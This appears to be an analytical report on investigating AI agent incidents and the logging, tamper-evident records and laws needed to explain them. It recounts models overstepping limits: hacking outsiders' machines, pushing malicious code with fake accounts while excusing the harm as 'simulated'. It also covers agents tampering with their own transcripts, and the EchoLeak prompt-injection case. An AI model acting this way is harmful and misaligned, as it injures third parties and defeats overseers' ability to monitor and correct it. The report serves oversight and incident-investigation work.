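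The fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, has had less scrutiny. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to quit didn't work. It then broke into an outsider's machine. It never called its environment simulated. It treated its targets as part of the exercise in 87 per cent of its reasoning passages, and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone unconnected with the exercise in about 1 per cent.

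### Did the prompt deceive Mythos 5?

The case that the prompt deceived the model is stronger than Anthropic's reversal might suggest. The people running the test told the model there was no internet, and it had to weigh everything else it saw against that statement.

An example with invented numbers shows how strongly signs of reality could compete with the prompt. Suppose the prompt makes a model 99 per cent sure that the internet is simulated, and each sign of reality is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Five independent signs would multiply the odds that the internet is real by 3⁵, or 243. The odds would rise from 1:99 to 243:99, a probability of about 71 per cent, so the model should conclude that the internet is probably real.

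But the signs may not be independent. Anyone who builds a replica with convincing certificates will probably give it convincing websites too. If the five signs always appear together, they count as one, and the probability that the internet is real rises only to about 3 per cent. A low probability could therefore be reasonable even after a model has seen many realistic details.

This defence is more convincing for certificates and web pages than for the rest of the run. Someone designing a hacking exercise has little reason to make a contestant hunt for a phone number or cryptocurrency to pay for one, as Mythos 5 did. When security firms' scanners installed its package, the model treated them as scripted actors. It even counted the correct date as evidence of a simulation. If the model takes both ordinary and surprising facts as evidence of a simulation, nothing it is likely to encounter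 can count against that belief. Unlike the research model, Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

Anthropic also gave other models the same transcripts, up to the point just before the harmful steps. Mythos 5 held back in about 23 per cent of reruns of its own transcript, while the eight other models held back in roughly 53 to 100 per cent. All of them had the same false prompt, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation. However, the comparison covers only one turn, and a model may find it easier to abandon a plan that another model began. On the research model's transcript, which was more misleading, the research model, Opus 4.7 and the newer Claude Opus 5 almost never held back.

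The most plausible account is that the prompt gave Mythos 5 its false belief and biased reasoning kept the model from correcting it despite the evidence. July's explanation was right about where the belief came from, but wrong to imply that the model would have given it up once the facts were clear enough.

Anthropic's training experiments fit this account, although the company found no single root cause. Many of its training tasks take place in simulations, where a model that assumes nothing is real is usually correct. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic also trained an earlier version of the model further, with more tasks meant to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. This version's median score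 for biased reasoning was 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4 for the released model. If the model had simply misread the prompt in good faith, the extra training should have made less difference.

### Testing the tendency in simulations

To find out how general the behaviour was, Anthropic built new hacking exercises that could not be solved within the permitted scope and ran them on an internet simulated by another AI system. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of its released models carried it out.

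Mythos 5 doesn't stand out on every measure. It tried to probe or break out of its test environment in 59 per cent of runs on coding tasks that couldn't be completed any other way, compared with 70 per cent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its average score for biased reasoning was also slightly better than most older models' scores, so biased reasoning alone probably doesn't explain why it went so far.

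In every hacking run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it had said that something was fake. In 76 per cent of these runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted that the systems were real but decided the people were bots or actors. The model seems to have based its excuse on whatever it could still call unreal. But Anthropic stresses that the environment was in fact a simulation. The model's conclusion was therefore correct, and these runs can't show what it would do if it were wrong.

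### The same model with the internet switched on

In July Anthropic had suggested that the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had told them that they did have internet access. Another incident that month is relevant because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately enabled internet access in its own hacking exercise, so no misconfiguration misled the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) says that in the most severe case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

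The model's own words are more incriminating here than in the PyPI case. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, the model first ruled out one method because causing real-world harm was "completely off the table". It then wavered over whether it was in a simulation. Eventually it wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and carried on. The record of its reasoning is incomplete, because an AI system summarising it apparently refused to continue at one point, leaving a refusal in place of the model's thoughts.

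AISI was more cautious in August than Anthropic had been in July. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI as saying it was not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". Both organisations published investigations on 23 October.

Anthropic's reruns again suggest that warnings have more effect before an attack begins than during it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of reruns from one point in the transcript, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) adds that Mythos 5's rate fell to 13 per cent when Anthropic edited the model's notes before the attack to warn that real people could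 suffer. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2 per cent of reruns, or 5 per cent with explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

Mythos 5 responded to evidence that the developers were real at the early stage but not at the later one. A model that merely didn't know they were real should have responded both times, and one that never cared should not have responded at all. The result fits a model that weighs harm when it chooses a plan and afterwards defends the plan. But the edits differed in kind as well as in timing. The early one was a warning in the model's own notes, which a model may trust more than evidence it finds elsewhere. A cleaner test would insert the same warning in the same place at both stages.

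AISI ran its own experiments in simulated copies of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

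Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of misalignment, even though the model was arguably right about its targets, since these copies were simulations too. Their advice seems sound, because an invalid argument that happens to reach the right conclusion in a simulation could just as easily lead the model to the same conclusion about real people.

The two investigations differ on why newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the competing explanations as improved training and awareness of being tested. If newer models hold back because they suspect a test, their better scores are weak evidence of what they would do to a target they believed was real.

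METR is separately investigating the four intrusions that Anthropic reported, but it had apparently not published its findings by 5 November, when it released a report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is not part of METR's work on the hacking incidents. Until METR's findings appear, the September conclusions rest on experiments that Anthropic designed and ran itself, with language models grading most of the results. Outsiders can read the published transcript of the PyPI run, but they can't restart the run at action 67 without access to Mythos 5, which Kumari says remains restricted to selected partners.

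## What would have to be logged to make the question answerable?

Anthropic could restart its models in the middle of an intrusion because it had kept the transcripts and still had the models. The company with the false order report may have kept only the report and a list of the tools the agent called. If so, it can't question the agent about the 412 rows, rerun the agent with different evidence or read its activations, and it will probably never learn whether the agent registered that the rows were false.

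Public databases of AI incidents hold even less. A typical entry is the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), from a monitor that draws on news articles. Its AI-generated summary attributes the intrusions to misconfigured test environments. The entry dates from 1 September, eight days before Anthropic blamed biased reasoning as well. The monitor doesn't collect transcripts, so readers of the entry couldn't have discovered that its explanation was incomplete.

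### From possible causes to records

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the things that could have caused an incident and work out which records would test each one. Like accident investigators in aviation, they treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes, which they sort into three groups:

- System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one task to the next. They include its training, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its scaffolding, which is the software that passes text to the model and carries out its tool calls.
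- Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as a vague request, a tool that fails or a web page with false content.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action.

If the order agent overlooked the "example.com" addresses, it made an error of observation. If it mistook the identical timestamps for a sign of a batch import, it made an error of understanding. If it recognised the rows as false but reported them anyway, it made an error of decision-making. Ezell and colleagues stress that these labels describe observable flaws and don't imply a human-like mental state. But the manager sees the same flaw in all three cases, so the labels are useful only if some record shows at which stage the agent went wrong.

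The framework's case study is EchoLeak, a weakness in the AI office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would want the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and its outputs. They would also want a history of changes to Copilot's defences, to check whether Microsoft's fix addressed the right cause.

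"Incident Analysis for AI Agents" groups the necessary information into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. A table matches each item to the causes it can test. For cognitive errors, it lists the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, timestamps and similar metadata, and whatever someone needs to run the system again. It treats the material the agent received, such as web pages and tool results, as evidence about context only. That seems too narrow, because nobody can say that an agent overlooked an address without a record showing that the agent had received it.

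The easiest item to forget is the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a web-browsing agent whose log may consist of screenshots, which wouldn't show that somebody had agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session. For the order agent, the important state is which database the tool was connected to that day, which the transcript may not show.

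Without such records, people tend to blame the agent for faults in its surroundings. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues examined a test in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed, had judge models read the logs, and then checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Eight of these had faults in the database or the grading, and the rest had ambiguous instructions or expected answers that conflicted with the airline's policy. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

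Kirgis and colleagues also point out that an agent's instructions come from whoever set the task, the scaffolding and the model's provider. This can make it hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw, even with a good log.

### What one agent leaves on disk

OpenClaw, the program that deleted much of a Meta director's inbox, is an example of ordinary software that doesn't log enough to answer the question. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, installed it on a virtual machine and gave it one task at a time. They copied the disk after each task and compared successive copies to see which files had changed.

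The agent's session transcript records the conversation, and each tool call has an identifier that links it to its result. Deleting a session only renames the transcript file. When the software compacts the context, it adds an entry to the transcript, so an investigator can see where the agent's information may have changed.

But three important records are missing or short-lived. First, OpenClaw doesn't store the context it sends to the model. It assembles this text from instructions, memory files and tool descriptions, all of which may have changed by the time anyone investigates. An investigator can recover some old versions of a memory file from the agent's reads and edits, but not changes that the user made directly. Second, OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours. Third, it can store only the reasoning that the model's provider sends back. For leading models such as Claude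 and Gemini, this is a summary, sometimes with an encrypted version that the user can't read.

The 24-hour limit may matter for the inbox case, where nobody has established whether the model received the orders to stop. The transcript records the time of each user message. The runtime log tracks each stage of a run, so it might have shown whether the software held the orders in a queue, but only if somebody copied the log within a day.

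Gruber and Hilgert also describe how OpenClaw transcripts can mislead anyone tracing false data to its origin. When an agent hands part of its work to a subagent, the subagent's transcript labels the instructions as coming from a "user", although the first agent wrote them. Suppose an agent invents 412 orders and passes them to a subagent as last quarter's orders. In the subagent's transcript, it would look as if a person had supplied the rows. An investigator would have to follow the recorded link between the two sessions to find that they came from the first agent.

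### Five questions and their records

The table lists the records that would let someone investigate an incident like the false order report. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing the data even slightly gives a different hash, so someone can later compare hashes to check whether two copies are the same. Sampling settings control how randomly a model chooses each token.

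| Question | Records to keep | What they could settle about the order report |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model see? | The exact tokens of every request to the model, including the system prompt; raw tool results; the text before each compaction and the summary that replaced it | Whether the suspicious addresses and timestamps reached the model, and whether a "placeholder" label was still in its context when it wrote the report |
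| Where did the data come from? | The source, time and hash of each item, every transformation, and messages from other agents | Whether the rows came from the live database, a test copy or code that an agent wrote |
| What did it reason? | The raw chain of thought | Whether the agent questioned the rows in writing |
| Can the run be repeated? | Model version, retained weights, sampling settings and a snapshot of the environment | Whether the agent still reports 412 orders when someone points out the addresses |
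| What really happened? | Network and system logs that the agent can't reach | Whether the agent queried the database, and what came back |

The first row lists both raw tool results and exact tokens because they can differ. Suppose the database returned the customers' addresses, but the scaffolding removed that column to save space. The raw result would suggest that the agent had overlooked an obvious sign that the data was false, but the tokens would show that it never received the addresses.

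Prompts that look identical can differ. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the standard template for the Llama 3.2 models inserts a date into the system prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the date changed, and so did the tokens in prompts that were meant to be identical. This alone produced up to 37.6 per cent divergence between chips that otherwise agreed. A model can also treat the date as evidence, as one did in Anthropic's intrusions.

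A log can preserve the exact tokens of every request without storing each request in full, because each one repeats most of the one before. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, each adding 1,000 tokens. Saving every request in full would take about 500 million tokens, or 2 GB at 4 bytes each. Saving only what each request added or changed would take about 4 MB and lose no information.

The provenance record in the second row gives a file's creator and upload time, so it would also have shown that the OpenAI agent cited its own upload.

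The last row covers facts that the transcript can't establish. For example, the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. A log of outgoing connections would have shown that the test machines were reaching outside addresses. Anthropic instead had to look through transcripts for signs of internet access, and the first pass of its wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Anthropic didn't find the earliest intrusion, from January 2026, until August. The Office of Rep. Casar complained that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

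Investigators also need a way to match these records to each other. OpenClaw's call identifiers appear in both its transcripts and its runtime logs, so an investigator can match the two while both exist. Records from different companies may share only approximate times, which is one reason Kirgis and colleagues want standard log formats.

### Why the table leaves out activations

An investigator can usually recompute a model's activations later, because the activations at a given token depend only on the model's weights and the tokens up to that point. Randomness affects only which token the software picks next, and a stored transcript already records every pick. The investigator runs the stored tokens through the same model, without generating new ones, and saves the activations.

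Storing all the activations during the run would be expensive. Take a hypothetical model with 80 layers, each producing a list of 8,192 numbers for every token, at 2 bytes per number:

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB per token

Storing the activations for a million tokens would take about 1.3 TB, counting only one list per layer. The token numbers, at 4 bytes each, would take 4 MB, over 300,000 times less. If the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack averaged 5 million tokens, their activations would fill about 8,500 TB, compared with about 26 GB for their tokens.

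The company also has to store the model's weights, but only once. By a common rule of thumb, a model of this size has about 65 billion weights, which take up 130 GB at 2 bytes each. The activations for just 100,000 tokens take up as much space.

Recomputing the activations requires the exact weights and all the tokens, including the raw chain of thought. An OpenClaw user who has only a summary of the reasoning couldn't do it even with a copy of the model. The provider might be able to, if it kept the reasoning or can decrypt the version it sent to the user.

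Recomputed activations may also differ slightly from the originals. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can come out a little different from a + (b + c). A language model adds up thousands of numbers at a time, and different graphics chips add them in different orders. Cooper and colleagues ran seven such calculations on three types of chip, using an existing method that keeps rounding errors small. None of the seven gave identical results on all three, although the largest difference was about five millionths of the output's scale. The order can also change on a single chip, depending on how many other requests the server is processing, according to *LLM-42* (2026).

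These differences have a large effect when a model writes new text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that a tiny change can alter which token the model selects when the leading candidates are almost equally probable. The model then continues from a different text. Cooper and colleagues cite an experiment in which reasoning models always chose the most probable token, with no deliberate randomness. At the usual 16-bit precision, the models' answers still diverged within about 100 tokens on practically every problem when the researchers changed the chips or the number of simultaneous requests.

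Recomputing activations is much less vulnerable to small rounding differences, because the stored tokens keep the model on the original text. If a probe gives a score of 0.97 and the alarm threshold is 0.5, these differences are unlikely to matter, but a score of 0.501 might fall below the threshold on another chip. In models that send each token through only a few of their many components, a tiny difference could occasionally have a larger effect by changing which components process the token.

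An investigator can check for this by repeating the calculation on several chips and seeing how much the reading varies. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly measures how token probabilities vary between runs, instead of only comparing the final text. The company could also save the original activations for a few tokens in each run. A sample of 100 tokens would take about 131 MB and would show how closely the recomputed values matched the originals.

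Fixing the order of the additions is a more thorough solution. Cooper and colleagues wrote software that does this, and the calculations it covers gave identical results on all three types of chip. The software handles the largest share of a model's arithmetic but leaves some parts to ordinary code. It would also have to be running during the original incident, since an investigator who installs it afterwards can only make the reruns agree with one another.

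### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An investigator can't rely on a log that the agent was able to edit. *When the AI lies to its own logs*, a post on security practitioner Fortuna's personal blog, calls such a log an "untrusted witness" and recommends storage that neither the agent nor anyone else can silently overwrite. In real incidents, the Replit agent contaminated the evidence of its own actions, and agents in the Hugging Face attack altered some of their transcripts.

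A second record of the agent's tool calls can reveal some tampering. Gruber and Hilgert suggest looking for calls that appear in OpenClaw's runtime log but are missing from the transcript. But both files normally sit on the machine where the agent works, so an agent that can run commands there might change both, unless its operator has restricted it.

A hash chain makes changes easier to detect. The logging software computes a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the previous hash:

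hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the hash of entry n. If the order agent later changes entry 50 from "query failed" to "412 rows returned", the hashes of entry 50 and every entry after it no longer match.

An agent with full control of the log could change an entry and then recompute the whole hash chain. So the company has to send the latest hash to a separate system at regular intervals, say every minute, using an account that the agent can't access. If the agent then rewrote the log, the new chain wouldn't match the hashes already sent.

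A hash chain makes the log tamper-evident, but it doesn't make the entries true or complete. If the agent writes its own description of each tool call, the chain will preserve a false description. The logging software should therefore sit between the agent and its tools and copy the traffic directly. The order database should also keep its own query log, so that the investigator has a second record of the same queries.

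### Making agents state their sources

A log records the data an agent received, but not how the agent interpreted it. A company could try to fill that gap by requiring the agent to state the source and reliability of any data before using it. For example, the order agent might have to write: "Source: database tool, connection orders_test. Reliability: low, because every customer has an example.com address."

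A reliability rating is useful mainly because the agent records it before anyone knows there is a problem. If the agent rates the rows as unreliable and then reports them without a warning, the rating counts as an admission that it doubted them. A rating of "high" is weaker evidence because it can serve as an excuse, and the agent may start giving that rating to everything.

The requirement would also change what agents do. The status line that Sethi and colleagues added had a large effect on behaviour. Anthropic's experiments show that a statement in a model's own reasoning can strongly affect what it does next. Its unreleased research model always stopped when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never stopped when the statement was that the internet was simulated. The model stopped in 14 per cent of reruns after a neutral opening and in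 5.5 per cent with no added opening.

Anthropic wrote those statements, so an agent's own words may have a weaker effect. But the result suggests a serious risk. If the order agent wrongly writes "Source: live database. Reliability: high", it may treat the rows as genuine for the rest of the run and miss a later sign that it might otherwise have noticed. The wording of the form also matters, as it does for follow-up questions. A field labelled "Is this data real?" would lead the agent to consider that the data might be fake, while one labelled "Source" might not.

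It would be safer for the logging software to fill in the source and the time, since it has access to which connection was used and when. The agent would then add only its judgement of reliability and its reasons. In the order example, the words "orders_test" might be enough to prevent the false report.

A company that mainly wants accurate reports should probably accept the change in behaviour, since it is mostly for the better. Researchers who want to know whether agents notice bad data without help have more reason to object, because the form prompts agents to consider whether the data is bad. They could run the same tasks with and without the form to see how much of the agents' caution depends on it, and whether it ever makes a mistaken agent harder to correct.

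### What the records reveal about the 412 orders

If the company kept everything in the table but didn't ask the agent for source statements, the investigator would begin by finding where the 412 rows first appear.

If the false rows first appear in a result from the database tool, four of the original six explanations remain. The connection record shows that the tool was connected to a test copy, and the exact tokens show whether any sign of this reached the model. If none did, the agent was deceived by convincing fakes. If the signs were there, the chain of thought may show how the agent interpreted them. A passage attributing them to a batch import would mean the agent explained them away, honestly or not. A passage such as "These look like test rows, but the manager needs a number" would mean it noticed the signs and passed the rows on anyway.

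If the rows first appear in something the agent wrote, the query log shows whether a query had failed. An error followed by code with the comment "placeholder rows until the database is back" points to placeholders that the agent later reported as real. The text before and after each compaction shows whether that comment was still in the context at the end. Without a failed query or such a comment, the agent more likely invented the rows without noticing. That inference is less certain, because an agent can also write placeholders without labelling them.

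Each missing record makes some explanations impossible to tell apart. Without the exact tokens, the investigator can't distinguish an agent that missed the signs from one that never received them. If only a summary of the reasoning survives, the argument about a batch import may be lost. Without the text from before compaction, placeholders that the agent labelled can look like data it invented without realising it.

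Even a perfect log can't always show whether the model noticed signs that the data was false. Suppose the signs reached the model, its chain of thought never mentions them, and it reports 412 orders. It may have missed the signs, or it may have noticed them and passed the rows on without saying so. The transcript could be identical in both cases.

If two runs of the same model have identical tokens, their activations are also identical, apart from rounding. A company that has kept the tokens and the weights therefore has everything that determined the model's internal state at each step, whereas a human witness might have had private thoughts that left no trace. But nobody has a reliable way to read from that state whether the model treated the rows as false, and more logging wouldn't help with this. The investigator can still use the records to ask follow-up questions, point out the addresses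 in a rerun and apply probes, and the results may make one of the two explanations considerably more likely.

### Privacy, storage and security

The most obvious objection to keeping all this is that prompts and tool results can include other people's names, addresses, medical details and private messages. Ezell and colleagues recommend putting only redacted logs in incident reports, while developers keep fuller versions for investigators who ask for them.

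Redaction can destroy the evidence, though. A standard privacy filter would replace every customer's email address in the order report with "[email]", removing the telltale "example.com". The company should encrypt the original and keep it separately, give most readers the redacted copy, and mark each redaction.

Under some customer agreements, the provider stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible, and suggest that providers be strict about which customers get these agreements. The customer could still keep its own log, but it would lack any reasoning the provider withheld.

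Storage cost is a weaker objection, at least for text. Taking snapshots of the environment and reading the logs cost more. A company can reduce the cost of snapshots by saving only the changes between them. Kirgis and colleagues argue that having a model go through a log a few times costs less than running more tests. That may be true of test results, but reading the Hugging Face transcripts was expensive even with AI readers. Most logs will never need to be read that closely, though, and storing them costs little.

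Deciding how long to keep these records is harder. Fortuna warns that relevant data in many systems expires within 7 to 30 days. In 2025 Anthropic's standard period was 30 days, or up to two years when it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic took ten weeks to find the false tip to the Philadelphia police and about seven months to find the earliest intrusion, so a 30-day limit would have erased the records of both before it found them. Ezell and colleagues propose a default period that developers extend when an investigation looks necessary. Riskier work, such as agents that can make purchases or help with financial decisions, would have a longer period from the start. That is a sensible compromise, although the order agent might not have counted as risky until someone acted on its report. Legal duties may also set a minimum.

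Security is the objection that should most affect how a company stores its logs. Anyone who reads a complete transcript of a break-in can learn how to repeat it. Tool results can contain passwords and access keys, so an attacker who steals the logs may get into every system the agents used. Retained weights need protection too, especially if the company withdrew the model because it was dangerous. Providers also have commercial reasons to keep raw reasoning and system details from outsiders.

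These reasons justify restricting access to the records, but not deleting them. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work on the developer's premises or through a specially built interface, so that weights and internal code never leave the company. If an access key is long and random, the logging software can put a hash of it in the ordinary log and keep the original in the encrypted store. An investigator can then confirm which key an agent used without being able to use it. Recomputing the activations would still require the original text, so at least one person has to be able to decrypt it.

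## Who has to keep these records, and who may examine them?

If the company with the false order report bought its agent from a software firm that built it on another company's model, no single organisation has all the evidence. The model's developer has the weights and often the only copy of the raw chain of thought. The company that deployed the agent has the database's query log. A supplier who bought extra stock because of the 412 orders has only the report.

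People harmed by an agent can often show what it did but not why. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports a Reuters finding that OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another on ten more websites, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site. The teacher could presumably find the edits in the site's history, but the agents' reasoning is in OpenAI's files.

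Testing a model in another organization's environment also divides the evidence between the two organizations. Anthropic's intrusions began in an environment that an outside partner had built. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. The company now asks outside testers of pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during every run. But the published guidelines don't say how long testers should keep those records, so a tester could follow them and still have no records to give an investigator three months later.

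### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit logging rules. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties haven't started yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them. They also don't cover most agents. The Act's high-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, but not compiling sales reports. Research and testing before a product goes on the market are largely exempt too.

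Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as those that cause a death or serious damage to property. Until they have informed the authorities, providers may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This would help preserve the evidence for a rerun. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it probably won't take effect until the same postponed dates.

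Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to document and report serious incidents. They can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic agree to report the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs and the inputs that contributed to them. They must keep this documentation for at least five years.

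California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models (roughly, those trained with the most computing power) to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A report includes the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, but the developer doesn't have to attach a transcript. Developers must also keep unredacted copies of their published safety documents for five years, but these are policies and assessments, not records of individual runs. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's definitions but sets a shorter reporting deadline.

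| Rule | Applies from | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice | August 2025 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
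| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |

None of these rules expressly requires anyone to keep the raw chain of thought, the exact tokens that the model received, or the text that a compaction summary replaced. They also don't require a developer to keep the weights of a withdrawn model or a snapshot of its environment so that investigators can question or rerun the model. Article 12 might eventually cover some of this, depending on how regulators and technical standards interpret it. The code of practice comes closest, because a root cause analysis has to describe the model's inputs, but a developer could write that analysis from an incomplete transcript.

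Courts can fill part of the gap. A US company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence, and the injured party can then demand it. In 2025, a judge in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chatbot outputs it would otherwise have deleted. However, such an order can't bring back a log that expired before anyone knew about the incident.

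The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce requests for access to a model and to appoint independent experts to evaluate it. An evaluation could in principle include follow-up questions and edited reruns. It is less clear whether these powers cover research models that never went on the market, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

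### When a reportable incident depends on deception

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth, which requires no actual harm, occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

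The definition doesn't mention what the model knew or intended. A developer could read it as covering behaviour alone, in which case a transcript showing a false entry in a monitoring log would be enough. But "deceptive" and "to subvert" both suggest a purpose. If the law requires one, a developer has to answer much the same question as an investigator of the false order report.

An agent might delete its own monitoring code and record the change as a speed improvement. If it mistook the code for something unnecessary, the description is an honest error. To prove deception, an investigator would need evidence that the agent recognized both what the code did and that the description would mislead people. A remark in the agent's chain of thought might be enough.

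To test whether the agent wanted to avoid monitoring, the investigator could rerun the agent with code that slows the program as much as the monitoring code did but monitors nothing. If the agent deletes that code equally often, it was probably trying to make the program faster.

The Hugging Face attack shows how hard the definition is to apply. METR found that at least 20 per cent of the agents whose transcripts it had were clearly interested in tampering with them. In the cases it saw, their stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The exercise tested hacking and wasn't designed to elicit deception, so the exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply. But a scorer that grades an exercise may not count as part of the developer's "controls or monitoring", and lawyers could dispute whether the agents demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

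The order agent would fall outside the definition even if it knew all 412 rows were false, because it deceived a manager and not its developer.

SB 53's deadline is another problem. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of the intrusions 41 days after publishing it. If SB 53 had required a report within 15 days, the state would have received that explanation. The code of practice handles this better, since signatories have to update their reports at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. California's 15 days also start only when the developer discovers the incident, which gives a company little reason to search its old transcripts.

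### Voluntary reporting and proposed laws

These rules don't cover most incidents in which an agent misbehaves without seriously hurting anyone. US Rep. Subramanyam complained to a reporter that he couldn't know whether the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented, because reporting such incidents is still voluntary. According to The Indian Express, he co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan proposal for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

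Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill, which leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act that is stronger in some ways, weaker in others, and would override a considerable amount of state law. California's and New York's reporting rules might not last long in their present form as a result.

In September 2026 OpenAI told ITPro that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment in training, evaluation and deployment. OpenAI said it would soon share a framework, and it published one later that month along with the six case reports that the Jamaica Gleaner described. Anthropic is also setting up a regular process, with criteria for what it will report and when. These commitments are useful, particularly for incidents that no law covers, but each company writes its own criteria and can change them.

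### METR's access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI invited the investigators from METR and Redwood Research for two days, then asked them back twice, for a total of six days. They could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they understood the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. The report would have missed much of this if OpenAI had kept to the original two days.

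OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. Six resembled questions that METR had earlier proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking exercise itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigation did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Edited reruns could help answer questions like the last one, but the investigators had no access to the main model. They had to judge what the agents recognised mostly from what the agents wrote.

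The scope also excluded the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, thinks the breach was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought, and OpenAI let them publish 30 of these. METR was allowed to say whether the redactions had removed anything important to its conclusions, and it said they hadn't, except where the report noted otherwise.

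METR's separate investigation of Anthropic's intrusions has more generous terms. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

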